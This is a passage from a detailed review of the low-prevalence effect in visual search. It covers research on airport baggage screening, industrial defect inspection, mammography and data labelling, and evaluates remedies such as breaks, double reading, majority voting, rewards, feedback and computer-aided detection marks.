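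Later accounts differ on how far the detection rate fell. Buser describes the fall in one place as about two percentage points, and in another as a drop from 94 per cent to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, reports a drop of 2 per cent followed by an increasingly rapid decline, which fits Buser's second account better. If that account is correct, the miss rate more than doubled within half an hour, from 6 to 13 per cent.

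Buser and her colleagues then ran a four-month field study at an airport where officers inspected cabin baggage from a quiet room away from the checkpoint. They asked 22 officers to work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while a control group of 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The first group could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average.

The longer sessions made little difference to overall performance. The average hit rate for projected threats was 85.5 per cent in the group with longer sessions and 85.7 per cent in the control group. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate declined over time only when officers inspected images at a fast pace, as Meuter and Lacherez had found. Differences between officers accounted for over five times as much of the variation in hits as time, pace, time of day and the stage of the study combined.

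Officers also became faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on, whatever the pace. Buser and her colleagues relate this to a theory by Rubinstein, who proposed that searchers save effort by speeding up and becoming less willing to say "present", which would be a change in criterion rather than sensitivity. The records are not enough to confirm a criterion change, because some of the bags sent for a hand search contained real prohibited items.

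The pattern resembles the low-prevalence effect, but prevalence stayed at roughly 2 per cent throughout each session, so the changes must have had another cause. Shorter sessions might prevent some misses at busy airport checkpoints, but officers would still be searching for rare targets.

The researchers suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Their evidence is weaker for a fixed session of that length, because officers could leave early if they felt tired. The data from the later minutes of long sessions came disproportionately from officers who still felt able to continue.

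### Breaks and prevalence over an hour

In an earlier experiment, published in 2020, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger varied both prevalence and breaks. Seventy-one professional officers inspected simulated cabin baggage for an hour on each of two days, three to five weeks apart. Guns, knives and bombs appeared in 50 per cent of the bags on one day and 12.5 per cent on the other. The researchers balanced the order across officers, which makes practice a much less likely explanation than in the experiment with newly trained officers.

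When threats were less common, the officers had lower hit and false alarm rates, and they cleared harmless bags faster. The effect took time to develop, even though the researchers had told the officers how common threats would be. Between the first and second 20 minutes, the false alarm rate fell at 12.5 per cent prevalence and rose at 50 per cent. The false alarm rate then changed little at either prevalence.

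The feedback in the experiment resembled that of TIP. Officers learned whether they had found or missed a threat but received no feedback on harmless bags, so they never heard about false alarms. They still became more conservative at the lower prevalence. Trying to balance the errors they heard about should have made them more liberal, so it cannot explain this result.

One group of officers took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of inspection, and the other worked the full hour without a break. Breaks had no measurable effect on hits, false alarms or sensitivity, and neither group's performance declined over the hour. The officers without breaks reported more distress, which could affect their work over months. The experiment was too small to rule out a decline of two percentage points in the hit rate.

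Officers' d' was higher when threats were less common. The researchers thought it implausible that officers had become both faster and better at telling threats from harmless objects. They suspected that the increase came from the way d' is calculated. That method relies on officers' suspicion varying as much among bags with threats as among bags without them, but it probably varies more among bags with threats, since some weapons are obvious and others almost invisible.

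They therefore used another measure, d<sub>a</sub>, which allows for unequal variation:

d<sub>a</sub> = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the standard deviation of suspicion among harmless bags divided by the standard deviation among bags with threats. If the two are equal, s is 1 and d<sub>a</sub> is the same as d'. The researchers estimated s at 0.65, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.89.

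Suppose that s is 0.65 and an officer becomes more conservative, so that the false alarm rate falls from 16 to 2.3 per cent and the hit rate from 74 to 50 per cent. The usual calculation gives a rise in d' from about 1.65 to 2, even though the officer is no better at recognising threats, while d<sub>a</sub> stays at about 1.54.

The researchers estimated s by comparing the two prevalence levels and assuming that only the criterion had changed. That assumption guarantees that d<sub>a</sub> will be about equal at both levels, so the result does not prove that rarity leaves sensitivity unchanged. In other experiments, if s is below 1 and d' stays the same as searchers become more conservative, their real sensitivity has fallen. The small average change in d' that Caruso and colleagues found could therefore hide some loss of sensitivity, at least in tasks that resemble baggage screening.

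### Airport Scanner

Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets than most laboratory researchers can, by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-ray images of luggage for forbidden items. They analysed how often players found each of 78 items between December 2012 and March 2013.

| How often an item appeared | Share of appearances in which players found it |
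|---|---|
| More than 1% of the time | 92% |
| Less than 0.15% of the time (30 items) | 27% |

The hit rate rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, which accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between items. On a logarithmic curve, the hit rate drops by the same number of percentage points each time an item becomes ten times rarer. The road-hazard experiment suggested a similar dependence on ratios.

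Reports give different sizes for the data set. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), a release from Duke University, where the researchers worked, gives 20 million searches, while APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives about 200 million. Even 20 million would be enough to measure hit rates for very rare items precisely, since an item that appeared in 0.01 per cent of those bags would have appeared 2,000 times.

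Half of all bags in the game contained a forbidden item, so players had no reason to expect most bags to contain none. A habit of answering "absent" therefore cannot explain why they missed so many of the rarest items. Mitroff suggested that players gave those items low priority. The same could happen at a checkpoint, where officers find many pocket knives and bottles but very few guns.

Players can miss a rare item almost as many times as one ten times more common, because they miss a much larger share of the rare item's appearances. In a million bags, an item present in 1 per cent would appear 10,000 times, and players who missed it 8 per cent of the time would miss it 800 times. An item present in 0.1 per cent would appear 1,000 times, and players who missed it 73 per cent of the time would miss it 730 times.

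The link between frequency and misses may not be entirely causal. The researchers analysed records from a commercial game and did not randomly choose which items would be rare. Some rare items may have been harder to see, and players had fewer chances to learn what they looked like. Players also risked only a low score. The laboratory experiments are better evidence that rarity itself causes misses.

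The curve also cannot continue indefinitely, because a hit rate cannot fall below zero. Even if it took a hundredfold drop in frequency to reduce the hit rate from 92 to 27 per cent, another tenfold drop would bring it close to zero. TIP records suggest that professionals do much better. The European airport's library had 1,000 images, with four views each of about 250 objects, so any one object appeared in only about 0.01 per cent of bags. Yet officers found more than 79 per cent of projected threats. They had more training than the players, and the images may have been easier. They may also have looked for guns or bombs in general, so a particular pistol they had rarely seen was still a familiar kind of target.

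## Defect rates and missed defects in factory inspection

Most factory inspectors find defects far more often than airport officers find guns, and the defect rate (target prevalence in a factory) varies with the manufacturing process. Someone can also recheck a part before it ships and count the defects the first inspector missed. Industrial researchers reported the low-prevalence effect in the late 1960s, more than 35 years before Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment.

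### Experiments on the defect rate

*Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976), a doctoral thesis that reviews the early research, describes a well-known experiment that Harris published in 1968. Harris gave four groups of inspectors a scanning task with a different defect rate for each group. Groups with lower defect rates detected a smaller share of the defects. The thesis gives no percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear from its account.

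In 1975 Baker and Schuck calculated d' from Harris's data, which requires a count of false rejections as well as misses. They found that d' did not differ significantly between the defect rates and concluded that Harris was wrong to say that accuracy had declined. Embrey thought each side was right by its own measure, because a shift in criterion alone can lower the detection rate. He also complained that Baker and Schuck never checked whether inspectors' suspicion varied as much among good items as among defective ones. As in baggage screening, unequal variation could hide a real loss of sensitivity.

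Fox and Haslegrave (1969) studied inspectors in a factory who checked screws for various faults. They wanted to know whether detection depends on the share of items that are defective, as Colquhoun's vigilance research suggested, or on the number of defects that pass per minute. When the screws were stationary, the share of defects detected rose linearly with the defect rate. When the screws were on a conveyor belt moving at 52 feet (16 metres) a minute, the defect rate made no significant difference. Fox and Haslegrave varied the defect rate themselves, but Embrey's account gives neither the rates they used nor any figures for false rejections. Without false rejections, we cannot tell whether the inspectors' criterion or their sensitivity changed.

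Embrey suspected that the speed of the belt had masked the effect. Early quitting could also explain the result, since an inspector can save time by cutting short the search of a stationary screw but not by looking away from a moving one. However, Sosnowy (1967) found nearly the reverse in a simulated inspection of ball bearings, where the defect rate had an effect only at a fast pace of 240 items a minute.

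Pacing also causes misses at any defect rate. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies of different products with similar results. According to Embrey's summary of this work, inspectors with more time per item reject more of the faulty items and more of the good ones. Drury, who compared the studies, explained this by dividing inspection into a search for possible faults and a decision about each one. On a fast belt, inspectors often run out of time before they find a possible fault.

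Two other experiments do not fit the simple account in which the criterion shifts with the defect rate while sensitivity stays the same. Wallack and Adams (1969) asked seven inspectors to find nicked or scraped conductors in batches of 260 electrical cables, with defect rates of 5, 15, 25 and 35 per cent. The inspectors did not seem to adjust their criterion to the defect rate. However, they had trained on batches with up to 80 per cent defects, and even 5 per cent is not very rare. In a 1975 experiment, Zunzanyika and Drury used defect rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent and found that both the criterion and sensitivity changed with the rate.

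### Ten months in a glassworks

Drury and Addison's *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973) uses ten months of records from a group of inspectors doing their ordinary job, checking glass items that Embrey identifies as colour television tubes. The inspectors looked at every item, and special examiners then rechecked samples of those accepted and those rejected. The defect rate varied naturally with the quality of the glass.

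Because the examiners checked both groups of tubes, Drury and Addison could estimate misses and false rejections without knowing beforehand which tubes were faulty. Let A be the share of tubes that the inspectors accepted, x the share of rejected tubes that were really good, and y the share of accepted tubes that were really faulty. Then:

defect rate = yA + (1 − x)(1 − A)

share of faults detected = (1 − x)(1 − A) / [yA + (1 − x)(1 − A)]

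For example, suppose inspectors accept 9,000 of 10,000 tubes, and the examiners estimate that 1 per cent of the accepted tubes are faulty and 20 per cent of the rejected ones are good. The inspectors caught 800 faulty tubes and passed 90, so the defect rate is 8.9 per cent and they detected about 90 per cent of the faults. They also rejected 200 of the 9,110 good tubes, or 2.2 per cent.

After twelve weeks, the factory moved the special examiners to a point just after the inspectors, so the inspectors learned of their errors much sooner. The share of faults they missed fell by half. Their sensitivity rose significantly, so they had not merely become more willing to reject tubes. Embrey was unsure of the reason, but thought the examiners might have taught the inspectors what the critical faults looked like. Because the comparison is between earlier and later weeks, other changes in the factory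 could have contributed.

The inspectors detected a smaller share of the faults when the glass was better, both before and after the change. Drury and Addison concluded that the inspectors were trying to keep the fault rate after inspection constant. According to Embrey, this rate was one of the main figures the factory used to judge the inspectors, and it also affected their relationships with customers. When few tubes are faulty to begin with, inspectors can keep the rate at its usual level even if they search poorly.

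The records from the weeks with faster feedback could also be explained by the inspectors adjusting their criterion to the defect rate to minimise the total cost of their errors. The earlier records do not fit this explanation, perhaps because the inspectors needed faster feedback to learn how common faults were.

Records like these support the claim that rarity itself causes misses less strongly than an experiment would. When a process goes wrong, faults may become easier to see as well as more common, which would raise the detection rate in bad weeks even if rarity had no effect. The examiners' own misses could bias the result the other way. They searched tubes that the inspectors had already accepted, where faults were rarer still. If the examiners also missed a larger share of faults as the glass improved, the inspectors' detection rate fell more steeply than the records show.

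Drury and Addison tested the assumption that Baker and Schuck had not, and found that inspectors' suspicion varied about as much among good tubes as among faulty ones. Embrey considered their study the best application of signal detection theory to inspection at the time. His main reservation was that they analysed the inspectors as a group, so a few people with poor sensitivity or an unsuitable criterion could have accounted for much of the poor performance.

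### Many kinds of defect, and doubtful ones

The overall defect rate overstates how often an inspector sees any particular defect. If 4 per cent of parts are defective and eight kinds of defect are equally common, each kind appears in only 0.5 per cent of parts. Like the players of the phone game, an inspector who finds scratches all day could still miss a rare crack. In *Studies of Visual Inspection*, Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973) observed experienced chip inspectors who had to look for eight kinds of defect at once. The inspectors worked quickly but not very accurately. In an experiment with steel hooks, Drury and Sheehan found that inspectors had a higher d' when they knew which kind of defect to expect.

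Defects of the same kind can also differ greatly in visibility. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) analyses the inspection of images of welds containing 105 flaws. Tight cracks were harder to see, whatever the thickness of the metal. A shallow crack that was easy to see in thin metal produced too little contrast to be seen in thicker metal. An irregular weld surface camouflaged the smallest flaws. A detection rate for "cracks" therefore depends heavily on which cracks the test included.

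In other cases the inspector sees the mark clearly but has to decide whether it is bad enough to count. Embrey cites a 1942 report by Raphael in which some fabric inspectors rejected 53 per cent of the product and others in the same group only 13 per cent. The specification allowed a tolerance of 3 millimetres, but nobody had told some of the inspectors. In another factory, the sales manager often asked an inspector to raise or lower the standard for certain faults depending on the market. If the standard changes at the same time as the defect rate, the miss rate can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how rare defects are.

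A vague standard might even reverse the low-prevalence effect. As with the blue dots, inspectors without feedback might begin to reject borderline parts when bad ones become rare.

Feedback from customers could correct such errors, but customers may take months to discover a defect, and many never report it. Their complaints can also mislead inspectors. Embrey describes a firm, studied by Belbin, where many complaints were about defects that nobody had told the inspector to look for. The inspector responded by rejecting more and more products for the wrong reasons. Customers never see the good parts that a factory scraps, so they complain only about missed defects, whereas airport officers hear mainly about their false alarms. Complaints should make inspectors more willing to call a part defective, but colleagues may push them the other way. In a hosiery factory, menders earned much more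 when inspectors classed a defect as repairable, and they pressured the inspectors into putting nearly all defects in that class.

### When the process improves

Suppose that 10 per cent of a plant's parts are defective and its inspectors catch 91 per cent of them. Engineers then improve the process until only 2 per cent are defective. If the inspectors still catch 91 per cent, the number of defective parts reaching customers will fall by four-fifths. If they instead keep y constant, as Drury and Addison thought their inspectors were trying to do, the number will not fall at all. In the table, the inspectors keep y at 1 per cent and reject no good parts.

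| Defect rate | Defects passed per 10,000 parts if the miss rate stays at 9% | Miss rate if y stays at 1% | Defects passed per 10,000 parts if y stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 9% | 91 |
| 5% | 45 | 19% | 96 |
| 2% | 18 | 49% | 99 |

At a defect rate of 1 per cent, the inspectors could keep the defect rate among accepted items at 1 per cent by accepting everything, but this is an extreme case. In laboratory studies, the miss rate rises too little to cancel out a large fall in prevalence, so customers would normally benefit from a better process, though less than the manager expects.

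*Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* raises the same problem with sampling plans, which specify how many items from a batch to inspect and when to reject the batch. Some plans allow for inspectors' errors but usually treat the error rate as constant, although many studies show that it changes with the quality of incoming items. A plant that improves its process therefore has to remeasure its inspectors' detection rate at the new defect rate.

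A prepared test with many defects will underestimate the share that inspectors miss on a production line where defects are rare. In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts of the sort used in nuclear weapons, with eight types of defect. They rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts and 35 per cent of the good ones, for a d' of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.3. On a production line where one part in 1,000 was defective, the same inspectors would reject about 400 good parts for every defective one they caught. No factory would tolerate that for long, so the inspectors would have to reject parts less readily, and would then miss more than 15 per cent of the defects.

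Measuring detection on the line takes longer as defects become rarer, and whoever rechecks the accepted parts may miss rare defects too. A measurement made too soon after the defect rate falls could also overstate detection. Embrey argued that inspectors' estimates of the defect rate lag behind the true rate, because they see a limited sample and people are slow to revise their beliefs. In his laboratory experiments, people adjusted their criterion to a change in the defect rate between sessions if they had feedback, and to a change within a session if he warned them. Inspectors who have neither feedback nor a warning might go on searching for weeks as if defects were still common.

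*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, a panel paper by See, Drury and colleagues, puts typical inspection error rates at 20 to 30 per cent. In it, Drury writes that human detection becomes ineffective when only one item in a million is defective. Factories with defect rates this low monitor the process instead. If the average size of a part has drifted, for example, engineers can infer that defects have become more likely even if nobody has found one.

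### Inspection after another inspector or a machine

An earlier inspection lowers the defect rate for the next inspector. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes a "fault rate effect", in which detection gets worse with each reinspection. In Belbin's figures for ball bearings, which Embrey cites, the first inspection found 63 per cent of the defects and the second found a further 16 per cent, or only 43 per cent of those that remained. The defects left after one inspection are probably harder to see, so rarity may not be the main reason for the decline. If the same people did both inspections, they may also have repeated their mistakes.

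Machines increasingly do the first inspection. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* describes new imaging equipment and an AI tool whose results technicians will still review. See and colleagues warn that when a machine finds the defects, an active inspector can become a passive supervisor.

When a machine inspects parts first, how often a human inspector encounters defects depends on whether he or she checks the parts it rejected or the parts it passed. Suppose that 2 per cent of 10,000 parts are defective, and the machine rejects 95 per cent of the defective parts and 3 per cent of the good ones. It rejects 190 defective and 294 good parts, so 39 per cent of its rejects are defective, not far below the 50 per cent prevalence in most laboratory searches. Of the 9,516 parts it passes, only 10, or about 0.1 per cent, are defective. An inspector's detection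 rate on the rejects would be a poor guide to how many of those 10 the same person would find.

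## Remedies that leave the number of targets unchanged

Hospitals and airports cannot make tumours or bombs more common, and factories do not want more defects. But they can change how long people search, how many people check each item, what they tell or pay the searchers, what question the searchers answer, and whom they hire.

A remedy can reduce misses simply by making people more willing to say "present", but when targets are rare, even a small rise in the false alarm rate produces many false alarms. In 10,000 mammograms at 0.5 per cent prevalence, cutting the miss rate by ten percentage points finds five more cancers, while raising the false alarm rate by one point calls back about 100 more healthy women.

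A remedy can also reduce misses without reducing the low-prevalence effect, if it helps just as much when targets are common. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Miyazaki found that people detected more targets overall when they were video-recorded as they searched, but low prevalence lowered their detection rate as much as before. Many of the experiments below tested a remedy only at low prevalence, so they don't show whether it reduced the low-prevalence effect or would help just as much when targets are common.

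### Longer and more complete searches

Slowing observers down to keep them from giving up early has not removed the low-prevalence effect. The "speeding tickets" of 2007 made observers slower but did not change their accuracy, criterion or sensitivity. The effect also remained when Rich and colleagues (2008) made people wait a minimum time before answering. Peltier and Becker suggest in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* that observers with speeding tickets stopped searching at the usual point and then waited to press the key.

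Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) showed half the objects in each display first and added the rest a second later. In one version the two halves occupied separate areas of the screen, and in another they were mixed together. Neither version increased detection of rare targets.

Peltier and Becker tried to show people which areas they had not yet searched. An eye tracker followed each person's gaze, and a translucent grey cover either lifted from each area as they looked at it or fell on it after they looked away. In a cheaper version without an eye tracker, the cover lifted from one area after another at a fixed pace. Three experiments used crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and in the last, people searched for a T among Ls. Targets appeared in 10 per cent of displays, and each condition had about 40 students.

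| Task and feedback | Targets found, without and with feedback | False alarm rate, without and with | Seconds to a correct "absent", without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo, cover lifts where the person looks | 65.3%, 75.5% | 15.2%, 11.6% | 30.8, 37.8 |
| Waldo, cover falls on areas already viewed | 65.9%, 53.4% | 9.2%, 10.0% | 29.8, 19.4 |
| Waldo, cover lifts at a fixed pace | 71.0%, 59.1% | 21.9%, 27.0% | 28.1, 28.0 |
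| Letters, cover falls on areas already viewed | 34.7%, 32.2% | 2.3%, 3.2% | 5.5, 6.4 |
| Letters, cover lifts where the person looks | 34.7%, 36.9% | 2.3%, 6.4% | 5.5, 6.9 |

The first experiment looked promising, but the next two versions made people miss more targets. Peltier and Becker thought the covers might have discouraged second looks. When the cover fell on viewed areas, people returned to only 13 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent without feedback. Each area of a Waldo drawing contains many figures, so someone who looked there once could easily have missed Waldo. The letter displays avoided this problem by having only one letter per area, but feedback still didn't help.

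Drew and Williams (2017) reached the same conclusion in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*. In six experiments, 109 people looked for a faint shape in outdoor photographs or in a texture resembling a mammogram. In five of the experiments, feedback never raised the hit rate by more than two percentage points. In the other, people gave an answer, saw the ten areas they had viewed least, and could then change their answer. Their hit rate was 80 per cent, against 71 per cent without feedback, and they made fewer false alarms.

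However, the highlighted areas included the target on only about 8 per cent of the trials that had one, and people did no better on those trials. The benefit also disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated the experiment with targets in half the displays instead of a quarter. They concluded that the one good result was a false positive. The repeat is weaker evidence than it seems, because people already found about 86 per cent of targets and had less room to improve. But the feedback can hardly have helped people find targets when it seldom highlighted the areas that contained them.

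### A second searcher

In one of the 2007 baggage experiments, two people searched together, and later accounts of the result conflict. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists searching in pairs among the methods that failed, while Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites the experiment in support of double reading, where two people read each image. Both accounts could be right if pairs found more targets than one person did but still missed a larger share of them when targets were rare than when they were common.

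Kunar also describes a later experiment in which pairs missed fewer cancers in a laboratory mammogram task. Pairs in the same room had better sensitivity, while the improvement for pairs in separate rooms came from a smaller shift in criterion.

The benefit of a second reader depends on how a clinic combines the two readers' answers. Suppose each reader misses 30 per cent of cancers and raises false alarms on 8 per cent of healthy women. If their errors are independent and the clinic recalls a woman when either reader is suspicious, the two readers together will miss only 9 per cent of cancers, but the false alarm rate will rise to about 15 per cent. Real errors overlap because some cancers are hard for everyone to see, so a second reader would probably catch a smaller share of the remaining targets, as the second inspection of Belbin's ball bearings did.

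Double reading also needs twice as many readers. Two people can instead each look for a different kind of target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) reports Menneer and colleagues' finding that this reduced misses at low prevalence, compared with asking one person to look for everything.

### Majority votes

Companies that label data for AI systems often have several people judge each item and accept the majority answer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on judgments from an earlier blood-cell experiment. The students in that experiment knew how common blast cells were but received no feedback during the main task. When 10 per cent of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average.

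Epping and colleagues randomly drew one, three, five or seven judgments of each image and took the majority answer, repeating the procedure 100 times. Larger groups missed fewer blasts when blasts made up 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the images, but missed more when they made up 10 per cent.

To see why, let p be the chance that one person recognises a blast cell, and suppose that everyone has the same chance and judges independently. A majority of three gets the answer right if all three recognise the cell, with probability p³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3p²(1 − p). The gain over one person is:

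p³ + 3p²(1 − p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. If each person misses 30 per cent of targets, a majority of three misses about 22 per cent and a majority of seven about 13 per cent. With the students' miss rate of 51.1 per cent, the same calculation gives 51.6 per cent for three people and 52.4 per cent for seven. In this model, using seven people instead of one therefore raises the students' miss rate slightly and takes seven times the work.

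Epping and colleagues call this a special case, because p varies from cell to cell. A large group finds nearly every cell that most people recognise and misses nearly all the others. Suppose that 60 per cent of blasts have a p of 0.6 and the rest have a p of 0.32. The average person still misses about 51 per cent, but a very large group would miss only 40 per cent. An organisation therefore needs to know how many targets most of its reviewers miss, which it cannot learn from their average miss rate.

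Voting removes errors that differ from one person to the next, but not a bias that everyone shares. In the bell-curve model, the average target lies d'/2 above the midpoint between the two curves, so a searcher whose criterion is higher than that will reject it. If rarity has pushed everyone's criterion above that point, adding votes makes the group more likely to reject an average target.

Requiring fewer votes to flag an item can counteract reviewers' reluctance to say "present". Suppose seven independent reviewers each miss 51.1 per cent of targets and raise false alarms on 5 per cent of other items. If two votes are enough, the group misses 7 per cent of targets and raises false alarms on 4.4 per cent of other items. These figures are optimistic, since real reviewers tend to miss the same targets, but they show that a majority rule can waste useful information when nearly everyone is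 reluctant to say "present".

### Rewards for rare targets

Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona found that a large enough reward could restore people's detection of rare targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues mention two later studies, by Won and Leber and by Clark and Gilchrist, with contradictory results.

Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested rewards in a timed search task where people had to remember three possible targets, some more common than others. Participants earned points that counted as entries to a £25 lottery. When rarer targets were worth more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets were worth the same. This comparison is between two online experiments with 36 people each. Prevalence still had more influence than reward, though a bigger prize might have had a bigger effect.

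Paying officers for each gun they find would be difficult at an airport, since an officer might go years without finding one. Some airports reward officers for detecting projected threats, but that remedy depends on adding targets.

### False feedback and motivation

Schwark and colleagues (2012) falsely told people that they had missed a target on some trials, which made up 20 per cent of the trials without one. These people missed fewer real targets but made more false alarms. They also earned and lost points for their answers, so the experiment did not test false feedback on its own.

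In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota removed the points. Sixty untrained people each searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. At intervals, one group read that most people missed 20 per cent of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40 per cent. A second group read that they were missing about 16 per cent, and a third received no feedback. The figures were invented, and everyone in a group saw the same ones.

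People who thought they were doing badly missed fewer cancers (by 1.6 standard deviations) and made more false alarms (by 1.3) than those without feedback. They also searched longer before saying "absent". Their d' did not differ reliably, so the main change was in their criterion. Surprisingly, they reported less effort and motivation than people who thought they were doing well. Positive feedback had no detectable effect on errors.

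In a second experiment, the researchers also told people that they were making too many false alarms. This should have encouraged them to reduce both kinds of error. Instead, their false alarms increased, and the reduction in misses was no longer statistically reliable.

False feedback would be hard to justify in the workplace. A hospital would have to lie to its radiologists about how many cancers they had missed, and those who found out would have good reason to distrust genuine feedback afterwards. If scores affected pay or retraining, the hospital could also punish people for errors they had not made. A hospital that wants a more liberal criterion might get the benefit honestly by telling its radiologists how many extra recalls it will accept for each additional cancer found.

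Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota also tried two more honest ways to motivate people. In the first, people signed a pledge to search as well as they could. Those who signed before looking for a T among Ls missed fewer targets than those who did not, with no reliable increase in false alarms. But the signers had also read a statement about the importance of finding rare targets in mammograms and baggage, so the statement, rather than the signature, may have helped. The same pledge made no measurable difference when people searched mammograms.

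In the second experiment, people read about breast screening before they searched. One version was neutral, while the other stressed the harm of wrong diagnoses and said that the research might help save lives. People who read the second version missed fewer cancers, by 0.9 standard deviations, and their false alarm rate did not differ reliably. This is the most attractive result of the five experiments because the method required no deception and had no obvious drawback. However, each group had only 20 people, who searched for a single session at 4 per cent prevalence. Radiologists already know why cancer matters, so reminding them may achieve much less.

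### Choosing the item most like a target

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick the object most similar to the target in every display, instead of asking whether a target was present. People could therefore no longer end the search by answering "absent". In three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, the low-prevalence effect was strong with the usual question and undetectable with the new one.

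This method identifies a suspicious object in every display, including those without a target. An airport using it would have to open every bag, or someone would have to decide which of the identified objects were weapons.

Gillies and Kosovicheva tested that second decision in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*. People clicked on the most T-like shape among many near-Ts, then said whether it was a true T. They were less likely to accept a true T when true Ts were rare. Similarly, people watching videos of traffic located the hazards regardless of prevalence, but they less often said they would need to respond to them when hazards were rare.

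These results fit Wolfe and Van Wert's distinction between the quitting threshold and the criterion. Asking for the most target-like object keeps people searching, but does not stop them from demanding more evidence when they decide yes or no. It might still help where a physical test can replace the yes-or-no decision. For example, an airport could test the most suspicious object in every bag for traces of explosives, if it had time.

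### Computer marks

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, found that people missed fewer rare masses when computer-aided detection marked them correctly, but missed more masses and made more false alarms when the mark was in the wrong place. In the task with several kinds of mass, the marks removed the measurable low-prevalence effect. The researchers proposed that people rely too heavily on the marks and search the rest of the image less carefully. Drew and Williams report eye-tracking evidence that marks draw attention away from unmarked areas.

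Kunar tested whether the timing of the marks could reduce this problem. In each condition, untrained people searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which showed a cancer. The computer marked the cancer correctly in 60 of those 100 images, marked the wrong place in another 20, and left the remaining 20 unmarked. It also marked 225 of the 900 images without cancer.

When people searched the image before seeing the computer's marks, they missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks appeared with the image, and they made no more false alarms. Letting people choose whether to see the marks worked less well, because they asked for them on only 34 per cent of trials. To get the benefit, a hospital would have to show the marks every time, after the radiologist's own search. However, Du-Crow and colleagues found that people who expected marks later covered less of the image in their first search than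 people who expected none, perhaps because they expected the computer to catch what they missed.

Cancers are rarer among the images the computer leaves unmarked, just as faulty parts are rarer among those a machine has already passed. In Kunar's experiment, 10 per cent of all images showed cancer, but only 20 of the 695 unmarked ones did, or 2.9 per cent. If the computer performed equally well in a screening programme where 0.6 per cent of women had cancer, prevalence among the unmarked images would be about 0.16 per cent. Only about one mark in 70 would correctly show a cancer, so radiologists might also learn to ignore the marks.

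A more accurate AI system would leave fewer cancers unmarked and make fewer false marks. It should prevent more misses in total, but a radiologist who came to trust it might miss a larger share of the few cancers it failed to mark. To measure this, researchers need to report misses separately for cancers that the system marked correctly, marked wrongly or did not mark.

*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (2024) found that telling people how accurate the computer is made their decisions worse, although this might be expected to keep them from relying on it too much. The test used 200 mammograms, 12 of them with a cancer. The wording of the computer's advice also affects how well people detect rare cancers, according to *The message matters* (2024). A hospital therefore has to test radiologists and the system together, at low prevalence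 and with the messages the radiologists will see, rather than judge the system from its accuracy alone.

### Choosing and training searchers

People differ greatly in how well they find rare targets. In Schwark and colleagues' study of 40 people, three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker therefore looked for tests that would identify good searchers. Their 141 students did a letter search at 10 and 50 per cent prevalence, took tests of visual memory, vigilance and control of attention, and completed a personality questionnaire.

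Five measures together explained 52 per cent of the variation in performance at low prevalence. The best predictor was the score at 50 per cent prevalence, which correlated at 0.67 with the low-prevalence score and would explain about 45 per cent of the variation alone. Better visual memory, vigilance and control of attention also predicted success, as did introversion. None of the five measures predicted significantly more false alarms, so they seem to identify people with better sensitivity rather than a more liberal criterion.

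The possible gain from selection is large. On average, students found 40 per cent of the targets at low prevalence and 58 per cent at high prevalence. If scores follow a bell curve, hiring the half with the best predicted performance would raise the low-prevalence average to about 52 per cent. A real employer would probably gain less, because Peltier and Becker fitted the prediction to the same students whose performance it explains, and experienced officers may differ less from one another than students do. The people selected would still miss more targets when targets became rare.

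Students who scored higher at low prevalence also took longer to say "absent". The correlation was 0.79, higher than the score's correlation with any of the five measures. People who choose to keep looking find more targets, but forcing people to wait apparently doesn't help. An employer who selects careful searchers therefore has to allow them more time per item, or their advantage may disappear.

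Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, found that low target prevalence impaired older adults' searches less than younger adults'. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota attribute this to older people's higher quitting threshold, which again suggests this advantage would depend on having enough time to search.

Training can improve the sensitivity of existing staff. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a bomb can look like almost anything, whereas phones, shoes and hairdryers are much more predictable. They taught one group of novices to recognise only dangerous objects in X-ray images, a second group only safe objects, and a third group both. Each person studied 196 objects before searching new bags.

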